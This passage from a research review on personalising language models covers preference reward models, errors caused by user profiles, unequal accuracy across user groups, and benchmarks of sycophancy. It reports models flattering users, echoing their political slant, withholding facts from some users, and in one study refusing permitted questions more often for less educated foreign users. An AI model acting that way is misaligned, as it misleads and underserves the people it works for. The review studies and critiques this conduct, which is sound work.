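| Memory in the prompt | 54.2% | 58.1% |
| Persona and past examples in the prompt | 55.2% | 61.6% |
| PAL | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 54.9% |
| Pooled reward model | 64.3% | 68.3% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM with extra computation | 68.1% | 75.9% |

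A pooled reward model with no information about the individual did better than VPL and PAL. It had the advantage of training on thousands of comparisons from the same datasets, and the Chatbot Arena figures are imprecise because only 89 users were tested. Still, anyone who claims that tailoring works should show that it beats this baseline. P-GenRM does, but by only a few points on PRISM. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, scored only 56.5% on PRISM without user information and 57.8% with a persona and examples.

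VPL had looked much stronger in its original tests, scoring 74.8% on a dataset where pooled training scored 49.8%. But the researchers had invented the dataset's two users, one who cared only about helpfulness and one who cared only about honesty, and had removed the comparisons on which the two agreed. Real people agree about many things, have several preferences at once and are less consistent. Researchers still use such datasets, including for two of the three benchmarks in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026).

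Having a language model play the user doesn't solve this. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, GPT-4o read each participant's profile and conversations with four models, then ranked the models. It chose the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite only 68.8% of the time, so we shouldn't expect even a perfect system to score 100%.

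A system's predictions start to improve after only a few examples from a user, and more examples keep helping. With Ryan and colleagues' prompts, five comparisons were enough to beat a prompt with no user information on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra comparison, in tests with two to 15 per user. Data from similar users can also help, but only as a supplement to the user's own. The best version of P-GenRM averaged 16 scores based on the user's own history with eight based on similar users. With similar users alone, accuracy on PRISM was 57.7%, well below the pooled model's.

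### Whether people prefer the tailored model

A reward model that predicts preferences is useful only if people like the answers it leads to. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, each returning participant talked with four models without knowing which was which. They were an ordinary Llama model, a version trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, a version with soft tokens for that participant, and a Llama model with a profile in its prompt.

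| Model | Average rating compared with the ordinary model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | −3.6 |
| Pooled training | +4.3 |
| Individual training | +5.8 |

Most of the benefit came from training on a diverse group's ratings, and tailoring to the individual added only about 1.5 points. Profiles did poorly largely because the answers were shorter. This result may not apply to leading chatbots, as the researchers expect prompting to work better with stronger models than the small ones they used. The trained models' lead was partly due to their longer answers and greater tendency to flatter users.

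The small difference doesn't prove that people want the same thing. Kirk and colleagues point out that pooled training can tailor answers somewhat without a profile, because a question often reveals something about the person asking. Someone who asks how to pray during an illness will probably get an answer that suits religious users. An average can also hide a large gain for a few people with unusual preferences, whom pooled training serves worst.

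### The case for tailoring and the risks that come with it

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) lists what individuals and society might gain or lose from tailored models. It pairs benefits with risks because the two often have the same cause.

The most obvious benefit of tailoring is more useful answers. A tutor can build on what a pupil already knows, and a legal adviser can apply the law of the right country. Hardly anyone would object to tailoring answers to circumstances like these. But the better a system meets someone's needs, the more they may come to depend on it, and a company that profits from their attention has a reason to encourage that dependence.

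Tailoring can also be a way to respect people's values. WebGPT, an early model that searched the web, prioritised Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like. A tailored system could describe the kind of wedding the user would recognise. Tailoring is riskier in politics. If supporters and opponents of a carbon tax each hear mainly their own side's arguments, polarisation could increase.

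Kirk and colleagues count autonomy as a benefit because users gain control over how the model behaves, but this depends on the method. A user has that control when she writes her own instructions, but a system that infers her politics from her chats is profiling her, perhaps without her knowledge. The *PRISM-X* participants rated the acceptability of methods that rely on their explicit choices at 74.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics, chat history or psychological traits.

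Personalisation's greatest potential benefit for people whom standard models serve badly, such as speakers of neglected dialects and people with disabilities, is inclusion. But they may also have to do the most unpaid work to correct the system's defaults, and reveal the most sensitive information in the process. Someone who wants directions without stairs has to tell the system about her wheelchair, and the developer then has to protect that information.

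The taxonomy does not rank these effects by likelihood or severity, and it draws heavily on experience with social media and recommender systems. Its main practical lesson is that the risks depend on the method of tailoring. Inferring traits increases the risk of profiling, while learning from explicit ratings can reinforce a user's existing preferences. Kirk and colleagues therefore support tailoring only within limits.

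### When a label produces a stereotype

A system that knows only a label, such as "aged 72", has to fill in the rest from associations in its training data. Its answers may change a lot when it receives the label without getting any closer to what 72-year-olds think. Wu and Bodhwani summarise the point as "Movement Is Not Fidelity", and give a test that separates the two:

Δ = D(P_0, P_H) − D(P_g, P_H).

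P_0 is the model's distribution of answers without the label, P_g is its distribution with the label, and P_H is the distribution among real people in the group. D is a distance such as total variation. A positive Δ means the label moved the model's answers closer to the group's, and a negative Δ means it moved them further away.

Suppose 45% of residents over 70 support more car-free streets. Without a label, the model gives the supportive answer 60% of the time, a distance of 0.15. When told that the user is over 70, it gives that answer 20% of the time, a distance of 0.25. Δ is therefore 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10. The label moved the model's answers in the right direction, towards less support, but so far that they became less accurate. If the model had moved only to 50%, Δ would have been +0.10.

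Wu and Bodhwani also recommend rewording the label and including questions on which groups agree. If older and younger residents are equally in favour of cleaner buses, a model that changes its answer with the user's age reflects a difference that doesn't exist. Even a model that passes these tests represents only the group. Nearly half of the over-70s in the example support the policy, so age is a poor guide to what any one of them wants.

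A tester can check whether a profile is specific to one person by swapping it with another user's. Ryan and colleagues asked a model whether each persona strongly matched what the PRISM user had said they wanted from an AI. With the largest Llama model, 56.1% of personas matched the right user, but about 46% matched a user picked at random. The personas contained some information about the individual, but much of their content would have fitted many other people.

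## Keeping the facts the same for every user

Even a system that knows a user well can make an answer worse by personalising it, because some parts of an answer shouldn't depend on who is asking. A nurse and a ten-year-old need different explanations of how vaccines work, but neither should read that vaccines cause autism. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who's Asking?* that a system may adapt the phrasing and complexity of a response to the user but should keep the factual content the same.

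They limit this to questions that have one answer for everybody. When the facts depend on a user's circumstances, the rule is that users in the same circumstances should get the same facts.

| Part of the answer | May it vary with the user? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language, vocabulary, length | Yes | A shorter explanation for a child |
| Examples and order | Yes | A farmer's answer about global warming opens with drought |
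| Facts that depend on circumstances | Yes, if the circumstance really changes them | Whether the user may secretly record a phone call |
| Whether a claim is true | No | Human activity warms the climate |
| How certain it is | No | The margin of error on a carbon tax's effect |
| Facts that could change the user's decision | No | That a medicine for her condition exists |

Omissions are the easiest violation to miss, because an answer in which every sentence is true can still mislead by leaving out a fact that would have changed the user's mind.

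### A test with paired profiles

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, define the error that a developer should look for. A personalisation-induced error is a factual question that the model answers correctly without user information and wrongly with it. If M(x) is the model's most probable answer to question x, M(x, u) is its answer when it also has information u about the user, and y* is the correct answer, then

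error(x, u) = 1 if M(x) = y* and M(x, u) ≠ y*, and 0 otherwise.

The definition leaves out questions that the model would have got wrong even without a profile. To apply it, a developer asks the model the same questions twice, once with a profile and once without. Here are invented results for 200 questions.

| | Right with profile | Wrong with profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without profile | 169 | 15 | 184 |
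| Wrong without profile | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

With the profile, accuracy falls from 92% to 86%. This net drop understates the damage, because the profile made 15 of the 184 correct answers (8.2%) wrong and corrected three wrong ones. If it had corrected 15, accuracy would not have changed, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed all 15 new errors.

Some answers change whenever a model runs twice on the same questions, so the developer should also repeat the questions without the profile and count how many answers change. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 15 to 3 split. If the profile made no difference, each of the 18 changed answers would be as likely to get better as worse, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

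Testing a model with one user profile isn't enough. For each question, Akpinar and colleagues tried a person likely to ask it, a person with no connection to it, people with different levels of expertise and reading ability, a credulous reader, a sceptical one and a conspiracy theorist. A developer can find out which detail causes the errors by comparing profiles that differ in only one respect, such as two 40-year-old teachers with opposite politics.

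A changed answer is an error only if the question has one right answer for everyone, so the questions also need checking. Akpinar and colleagues kept a question only if two automated classifiers both judged it objective. This filter removed 1.4% of their trivia questions but 19.1% of their biomedical ones.

### What happens when the model has a long history

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, PFQABench, to measure these errors. It has 1,000 questions for 500 users, each with a long record of past chats. Half of the questions are personal and need the record. The other half are factual questions that the record can't answer, and they typically require combining facts about several people or things. The researchers picked factual questions that resembled the user's past chats, so someone who had talked a lot about one film director might get a question about where another was born. The benchmark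 is therefore a stress test, and its error rates don't estimate how often personalisation misleads people in everyday use.

The researchers tested three small open models with four ways of supplying the user's history. Accuracy on the factual questions was low, ranging from 8.8% to 40.4%, but the results table has no row for the same models without a history, so it doesn't show how many of the errors personalisation caused. The prompts also told the models to answer from the chat history or a summary of it, which is unsuitable for questions that the history can't answer. An experiment that varied how much of the history went into the prompt gives better evidence, because the models got fewer factual questions right when they had more history.

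Sun and colleagues suggest a mechanism. While a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Adding a user's history to question x moves the hidden state h by

v_u = h(x, u) − h(x).

The researchers propose that this shift lies partly along the directions that represent facts, so a change meant to suit the user also moves the model away from the correct answer. They call this entanglement. If the shift were at right angles to those directions, it would not affect the facts.

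To support the idea, they compared Llama 3.1 8B's internal representations of its responses with and without a history. The two were less alike when the history had led to a false answer than when the answer was still true. This fits the theory but is weak evidence, because a wrong answer contains different words from a right one, so its representation would differ whether or not preferences and facts are entangled.

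### Repairing the errors with FPPS

The researchers' repair is called Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS). It leaves the prompt alone and adjusts the hidden state while the model is writing.

1. **Choose a layer.** A model processes text in a stack of layers. For each one, the researchers measure how much the history changes the probability of the correct answer, and they choose the layer where it matters most. In Llama 3.1 8B this is layer 25.
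2. **Estimate the risk.** A simple classifier reads the hidden state at that layer and gives a probability p that the history is distorting a fact. Its training examples are factual questions that the history made the model get wrong, and personal questions that the model got right only with the history.
3. **Adjust the hidden state.** The hard version, FPPS-H, subtracts v_u whenever p reaches a threshold, which takes the history's effect out completely. The soft version, FPPS-S, adds γ(p − 0.5)s, where s points from the model's typical personal answer towards its typical factual answer and γ sets the strength. The mixed version, FPPS-M, makes the soft adjustment below the threshold and the hard one above it.

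For Llama, γ is 3 and the threshold for FPPS-M is 0.5. If p is 0.8, FPPS-M removes the history's effect. If p is 0.3, it adds 3 × (0.3 − 0.5) × s = −0.6s, which makes the model rely on the history slightly more.

The table gives Llama's accuracy when its prompt included a written summary of the user.

| Version | Personal questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 47.2% | 17.2% |
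| FPPS-H | 37.6% | 80.8% |
| FPPS-S | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| FPPS-M | 46.4% | 75.2% |

Across all 12 combinations of model and personalisation method, FPPS-M raised factual accuracy to between 58.0% and 85.2% and lowered scores on personal questions by at most 3.6 points. The soft version did little by itself, so most of the benefit comes from removing the history.

The method may not need to change hidden states at all. The classifier's examples of harm are all factual questions and its examples of benefit are all personal ones, so it may have learned only to tell the two kinds apart. If so, a developer could get much of the benefit by sorting questions first and leaving the profile out of the prompt for factual ones. This would also work with commercial models, whose hidden states outsiders can't change.

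Neither method can easily handle a question like "Can I take this painkiller?", which requires both a medical fact and the user's medical history. Removing the history could be dangerous. PFQABench keeps factual and personal questions separate, so it doesn't test this case.

Sun and colleagues also simulated people learning from a personalised model, using small language models as the learners. Each learner played a curious middle-school pupil, asked a larger model about things it couldn't answer alone, and then took a test. Learners with personalised teachers scored 10.5% lower on average than learners with ordinary ones. Adding FPPS-M to the personalised teachers raised their learners' scores by 7.0% on average.

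However, the ordinary teachers were told to explain each answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalised teachers were told to answer concisely from the chat history. A pupil would probably learn less from the personalised teachers even if the history did no harm, so the 10.5% can't be attributed to personalisation alone. It is also weak evidence about human pupils, who can look things up or notice that an answer seems odd.

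### Accuracy for different groups of users

Errors from personalisation matter more if they mainly affect people who already have less access to good information. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B for this pattern. They put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and varied the user's education, command of English and country. In one experiment, the biographies in each pair had very similar wording and listed the same hobbies but differed in the user's education. The table gives the percentage of school-level science questions that each model answered correctly.

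| User in the biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude answered the highly educated Iranian almost as well as a user with no biography, but scored 26 points lower for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4's score hardly changed here, though it fell by two to three points for less educated users in another experiment with different biographies. Llama did worse with every biography, including the highly educated American's, so any extra personal text seems to have lowered its score. A tester who compared only the less educated users with the "no biography" row would have mistaken Llama's drop for discrimination by education.

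Part of the problem was that Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users more often, averaging 10.9% of the time across the experiments, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It declined to tell one such user which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, though it answered the same question for others. Some of its responses imitated broken English.

The researchers accept that caricatures in the user biographies may have exaggerated the results. One user, for example, introduces himself with "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" The models tested are also several generations old.

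More recent studies have used more natural cues or newer models, but most measure something other than accuracy. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed real conversations from PRISM before questions about medicine, law, benefits, pay and politically charged facts, so the models had to infer the user's identity from the conversation. In some of these areas, the answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. For the same symptoms, the models were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor.

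These shifts in the probability of a "yes" were often small, but detectable across thousands of conversations. The largest average difference in recommended salary was just over $400. For medicine and law, the researchers had also picked the questions on which each model was least certain, where answers are easiest to change. They measured the consistency of the answers but not their correctness. Even so, the results show that deleting the stored profile isn't enough to keep answers the same, since an ordinary conversation can have a similar effect.

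*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added explicit demographic labels to clinical questions without changing the clinical facts. The labels changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%), though the rate varied widely between models. The labels were deliberately artificial, so this too is a stress test.

Accuracy can also depend on the user's language. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) found Llama 3.1 models less truthful in other languages than in English on 54 questions suitable for secondary-school pupils. The cause is probably a lack of training text in those languages rather than a guess about the user, but pupils still get wrong answers.

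*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) gives the broadest recent evidence on people who write to chatbots in imperfect English. The researchers translated real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency and gave a sample to 34 open models. Response quality, rated on a five-point scale, was 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, rated on a four-point scale. It was about 0.21 points higher for a model ten times larger. The study measured the quality of writing help, so it doesn't show that these users get false facts. None of these newer studies repeats the 2024 comparison of accuracy by education and nationality on the current leading chatbots, so it's unclear how much of that gap remains.

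### Facts that some users never get

A multiple-choice accuracy test can't detect omissions. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, looked for omissions in AI advice on quitting smoking, where official guidance sets out what works. In April and May 2026 they posed as 12 invented users of different ages and levels of expertise and asked six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, four questions. A program checked each response for seven kinds of fact, such as withdrawal symptoms, nicotine replacement and prescription drugs.

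GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs in 22% of its responses to 16-year-olds and 88% of its responses to 40-year-olds. All six models had a gap of this kind between teenagers and adults. Five of the six also gave fewer facts to users who claimed expertise. Claude Sonnet gave novices an average of 4.17 of the seven facts and experts only 2.74. The models may have treated expertise as a sign that the user already knew the basics. But a lung specialist who secretly smokes can know that a drug exists and never have considered taking it himself.

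The teenagers' case is less clear because age changes the medical advice. US regulators have not approved these drugs for adolescents. Yousefi and colleagues point out that a response can still name the drugs and explain why doctors don't usually start with them at 16. Their program searched for drug names, so it couldn't distinguish a recommendation from a warning. The invented users also differed in smoking history and occupation, so the study can't isolate the effect of age or expertise.

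The researchers then tried a system prompt that sets a "factual floor", a list of core facts that every user should get when relevant. The model could still change its tone, vocabulary and examples. With the prompt, the gap between age groups in mentions of prescription drugs fell to 10 points or less in every model. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 67 points to 5.

The prompt also had side effects on Grok 4.3, which had given the most facts without it. Its average on questions that weren't about pregnancy fell from 6.14 to 5.53 facts, and its responses shrank to less than half their previous length. Part of the loss was intended, because the prompt discouraged methods without good evidence, such as stopping "cold turkey". But Grok also mentioned health risks less often, despite an explicit instruction in the prompt to include them. A developer who adopts such a prompt therefore has to test it again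 on each model.

The prompt made an exception for pregnancy, when official guidance doesn't recommend these drugs, but not for age. Yousefi and colleagues conclude that a proper floor would also give minors advice suited to their age. Setting a floor is harder outside medicine because there may be no official guidance to copy. For a question about carbon taxes, someone has to decide in advance which facts every user needs, and people on both sides should have a say in choosing them.

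### ChatGPT's answers to users with different politics

The fear that each user will get their own facts is strongest in politics. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, the opinions of two invented Americans on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. One held views typical of Republican voters and the other held views typical of Democratic voters, but neither named a party. The researchers supplied the opinions through ChatGPT's memory in one version and its custom instructions in another. They then asked eight questions about other subjects and compared the answers with those for a user with no stored opinions.

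In answers about the world's three biggest problems, climate change came first for the Democratic user and for the user with no opinions. For the Republican user, environmental problems came third in the memory version and didn't appear in the custom-instructions version. Across the questions, the Republican user's answers put more weight on the economy and local action, while the Democratic user's put more on democracy and global action.

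But when the researchers asked how climate change affects the world, every user got much the same answer, covering damage to the environment and the economy. This pattern roughly fits the same-facts rule, since only the question about the biggest problems depends on values. The answers on voter registration were more troubling because, although they all supported registration, the Republican user's answers left out problems with the current system that the Democratic user's answers discussed.

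This is weak evidence either way. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu did not fact-check the answers, and they avoided questions with only one correct answer, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT told anyone something false. They asked most questions only once per version, so it is hard to separate the effect of politics from chance. By their measure of shared words, the Republican user's two sets of answers were no more alike (0.23) than the Republican and Democratic users' answers were in the memory version (0.24).

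### Does framing help people accept facts?

One objection to the same-facts rule is that people accept unwelcome facts more readily when the wording is familiar. If a farmer stops reading at the words "climate crisis", giving him the same answer as everyone else doesn't help him.

Most of the changes proposed in this objection are already allowed. The farmer's answer can open with drought, use examples from agriculture and avoid slogans he dislikes. Yousefi and colleagues write, "Vary the wrapping, not the contents." The conflict arises only if the system has to drop or soften a fact to win him over, for instance by calling the human cause of warming "debated". He might accept that answer more easily, but it would no longer be accurate. The system would also be softening the fact because of a guess about his politics, and he would have no way of knowing.

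Users seem to want a model to keep a correct answer when a website contradicts it. Most of the 299 American language model users surveyed in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) agreed that it should. The survey did not cover cases where the answer conflicts with the user's own beliefs.

Slanted emphasis is harder to detect than omission. An answer about a carbon tax could have four paragraphs on what it costs business owners and half a sentence on how much it cuts emissions. That answer would pass any checklist of facts, yet a business owner could easily conclude from it that the tax does almost nothing for the climate. To catch this, a developer could give the versions written for different users to similar groups of readers and ask each group how much the tax would cut emissions. If the groups' estimates differ, the framing has changed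 what readers believe about the tax's effect.

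## Testing whether tailoring narrows the answer or echoes the user

Questions such as "How can I earn some extra money?" or "Was I wrong to leave early?" have no answer key, unlike those in factual tests such as PFQABench. A tester can still compare a model's answers with and without information about the user, and look for two kinds of change. In preference narrowing, the user's profile leads the model to leave out options that would be useful to her. In sycophancy, the model agrees with her too much or adopts her outlook.

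Any extra text in a prompt can change the answer, so a good test includes some information that shouldn't matter. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which compares nine memories with no memory, includes "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk." If an answer changes as much after the houseplant memory as after one that identifies the user as a Republican, the tester has no evidence of political tailoring.

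The test also needs questions that a model can answer well only by using what it knows about the user. Otherwise a model that ignores all its memories would get a perfect score. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 100 such questions and 400 on which memories could do harm. Among 18 models, GPT-5.2 misused memories least often, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using them when it should. The median model failed 97% of the sycophancy questions. The researchers had searched for questions that made models fail, so this figure doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) makes finer distinctions, testing whether a system ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory as the case requires.

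### PRISK's four conditions

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a framework called PRISK (unrelated to the PRISM dataset). Each user has a profile of ten attributes, including age, job, mental health, emotional state and a stated preference. The researchers took some profiles from Reddit posts and generated the rest. They also generated past conversations that related to each question but didn't help answer it. Each model then answered with no user information, with the profile, with retrieved memories, and with both.

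PRISK has three measures. For irrelevant personalisation, a judge model checks whether the response brings in personal details the question doesn't call for. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained the difference between GDP and GNP to a retired police officer, then added that GDP resembles crime statistics. The preference narrowing score is the share of useful options the response includes. For sycophancy, the judge compares the response with a generic one and rates how far the user's stated preference has shifted the answer. All three scores run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean a larger change. The table averages them across the 13 models.

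| Measure | No information | Profile | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Including useful options | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Avoiding the user's slant | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

Profiles changed the answers more than memories did on every measure. The models differed most in how they handled irrelevant details. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini still scored 97.3 but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 10.7. These details are irritating, but adding a profile lowered accuracy on standard knowledge and reasoning questions by at most 4.3%.

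### Which options disappear

To measure narrowing, Wang and colleagues paired 100 advice questions with 50 user profiles. They collected every option that appeared in any of the answers, about 20 per question, and had a model mark the ones that would be useful to each user. If A is the set of options useful to this user and C is the set in her response, then

useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|.

If 16 of the 20 options would suit a user and the response she gets contains six of those 16, its recall is 6/16, or 37.5%. GPT-5.4's recall was 87.4% without user information, 66.4% with memories and 34.2% with a profile.

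Some of the omissions followed stereotypes. On a question about side income, users aged 22 or younger were more likely to see online surveys and small digital tasks suggested, while women saw crafts and fewer of the higher-level career options. Users in poor health were less likely to see consulting, which many of them could do. This pattern comes from a single question, and because the profiles differed in several ways at once, it doesn't show which trait caused an omission.

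Recall also falls when a response is shorter. In a closer look at two questions, 33 of 40 personalised answers contained fewer options than the generic answer. In the example above, a response with only the six best options for the user would score 37.5%, although she might prefer it to a list of 16. Testers should therefore report how many options each response contains and check whether the omitted options were worse for the user than those included.

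### Reversing the user's preference

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish two forms of sycophancy. In agreement sycophancy, a model excessively supports a user's good opinion of herself, such as by assuring someone who behaved badly that she did nothing wrong. In perspective sycophancy, it excessively adopts her viewpoint, which can happen without explicit agreement. For example, a model might explain a carbon tax to a business owner entirely in terms of what it costs businesses.

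PRISK's scores in the table concern the second form. In one case, a user's profile recorded that she admired logical positivism and disliked ordinary language philosophy. When she asked for an evaluation of J. L. Austin, a leading ordinary language philosopher, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that his work would probably meet with scepticism or outright dismissal. That would have been a fair answer if she had asked what a positivist would make of Austin. A model that can answer such a request is steerable, but her question was neutral.

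A tester can check whether the stated preference caused the slant by reversing the preference and asking again. When Wang and colleagues did this, 94.8% of the responses flipped to the opposite side. The rest of the profile stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the models were following the stated preference. The test was part of a follow-up on questions that had already produced sycophantic answers, so 94.8% is not the overall rate at which models echo users. Within that follow-up, sycophancy was seldom confined to a few unusual users. 57.8% of the questions produced it with at least three-quarters of the user profiles tried, and only 5.5% did so with a quarter or fewer.

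The judge's scores are less reliable than the reversal. With no user information, and so no preference to echo, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 49.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1, so the judge must have counted some ordinary differences between answers as deference. With a profile, their scores fell to 1.2 and 0.9. The profile clearly had an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain. Six people checked a sample of the judge's sycophancy ratings and accepted 84.8% of them, but they could see the judge's score and reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree.

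Wang and colleagues also tried a simple fix on five models. Before answering, each model had to consider whether it needed the user's profile and memories. This removed most of the irrelevant details, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score on this problem rose from 15.6 to 91.0. The fix helped much less with the other two problems. GPT-5.4-mini's recall of useful options rose from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% when it had no user information. Gemini 2.5 Flash's sycophancy score, where higher means less sycophantic, rose from 14.9 to 34.0, compared with 99.8 without user information.

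One likely reason is that the model reflects on whether to use the profile, not on which options its answer leaves out. It can correctly decide that advice on side income needs the profile, unlike a definition of GDP, and still omit consulting. Jain and colleagues suggest that a system could detect drift by comparing its answer with one written without context. It could then restore any missing options that would suit the user, though this requires generating a second answer.

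### Two weeks of real conversations

PRISK's users existed only as profiles. Jain and colleagues recruited 38 American students, who spent two weeks asking the study's chatbot whatever they would normally ask one, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then put ten requests for personal advice to five models under four conditions: no context, unrelated synthetic conversations, the student's own conversations, or a memory profile of up to 20 sentences distilled from those conversations.

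The ten requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and its users had judged every poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as agreement sycophancy if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the rate without personal context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | Rate without context | Own conversations | Memory profile |
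|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, a short summary of the conversations had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) likewise reports more sycophancy with memory systems than with plain chat history, and traces much of the increase to the step that extracts the memories. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, however, the prompt containing the memory profile also included an instruction to answer according to the user's personality, which may have mattered more than the facts in the profile.

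The synthetic conversations contained nothing about the student but still raised agreement by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the effect did not come from personal information.

The rates are debatable because the researchers shortened and rewrote the Reddit posts. In one rewritten post, the user asks whether it is wrong to want some quiet after work when a friend's guests stay until seven. "You're not wrong" seems a reasonable reply to that version, regardless of how the forum judged the original. The comparisons between contexts are more reliable because every context used the same ten requests.

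For perspective sycophancy, the students rated how closely short explanations of government policies matched their political views. Adding a student's conversations made no significant difference on average for either of the two models tested, but the match did improve when the model had inferred the student's politics correctly. Each one-point rise in the accuracy of that inference, on a five-point scale, went with a rise in the match of 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini, on a four-point scale. A model can flatter someone without any information about her, but it has to infer her politics to mirror them reliably. Low agreement sycophancy therefore doesn't rule out perspective sycophancy, and the two need separate tests.

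A stricter test counts agreement only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, applied this test to 14 models and 3,298 messages written for invented users. Putting the user's profile directly before the message raised unwarranted agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so the increase depended on the profile matching the message. When a long technical conversation separated the user's profile from the message, the increase shrank to 2.42 points.

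### A stated identity and a stated opinion

A profile may record that a user is a conservative, that she opposes a higher minimum wage, or both. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of identity and opinion. They wrote 450 political dilemmas, each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, low-paid workers earn 20% more, and 12% of small businesses move away. Thirteen models commented on each item under four conditions: with no user information, with a political identity, with a first-person opinion that revealed no identity, and with both.

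Three judge models scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The researchers calculated how far the score shifted when a model was given information about the user, then measured the gap between its shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users. A gap of zero means that the model's comments scored the same for both groups.

| Model | Gap from identity | Gap from opinion |
|---|---|---|
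| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

The more a model shifted with the user's identity, the less it tended to shift with the user's stated opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). Kimi-K2.5 even moved against the stated opinion. A test using only stated opinions would have rated it resistant to sycophancy, although it shifted enormously when told who the user was. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi's comment moved 6.9 points to the right, following the views expected of her group rather than the one she had just expressed.

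Bias was more obvious when users stated an opinion than when they stated only an identity. The share of comments that left out one side's facts was 9% without user information, 20% with an identity, 28% with an opinion and 39% with both. A user who has mentioned only her identity may therefore get a slanted answer that still looks balanced. Giving the model its own political persona changed its position, but barely changed how much users could shift it.

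Identity and opinions were not fully separate in this test. The "identity" was a paragraph based on a Pew Research Center typology, and the one for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" includes their views on abortion, same-sex marriage and military strength, so the model received opinions along with a label. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), models also inferred a political identity from four statements of a user's views. Some of the materials for the combined condition are faulty too. For example, one published narrative labelled right-leaning ends by arguing for a right to paid leave.

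A user can reveal her politics through her wording without stating them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten topics in three countries and found that politically loaded terms and premises also shifted the models' stance. A tester should therefore reword the question as well as change the user's profile.

### When the user wants a narrower answer

A vegetarian who asks for recipes wants the system to leave out meat, and a user with a bad back may be glad not to read about removal work. But leaving out consulting because a user is ill is a fault, since she never asked for that restriction and the option would suit her. PRISK partly captures this distinction by counting only options that would be useful to the user. However, its judge determines which options are useful, and it has no way to identify the suitable ones she would rather not hear about.

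Human raters in the PRISK study also scored the usefulness of responses from 1 to 5.

| Responses from the test of | No information | Profile | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Narrowing | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Sycophancy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

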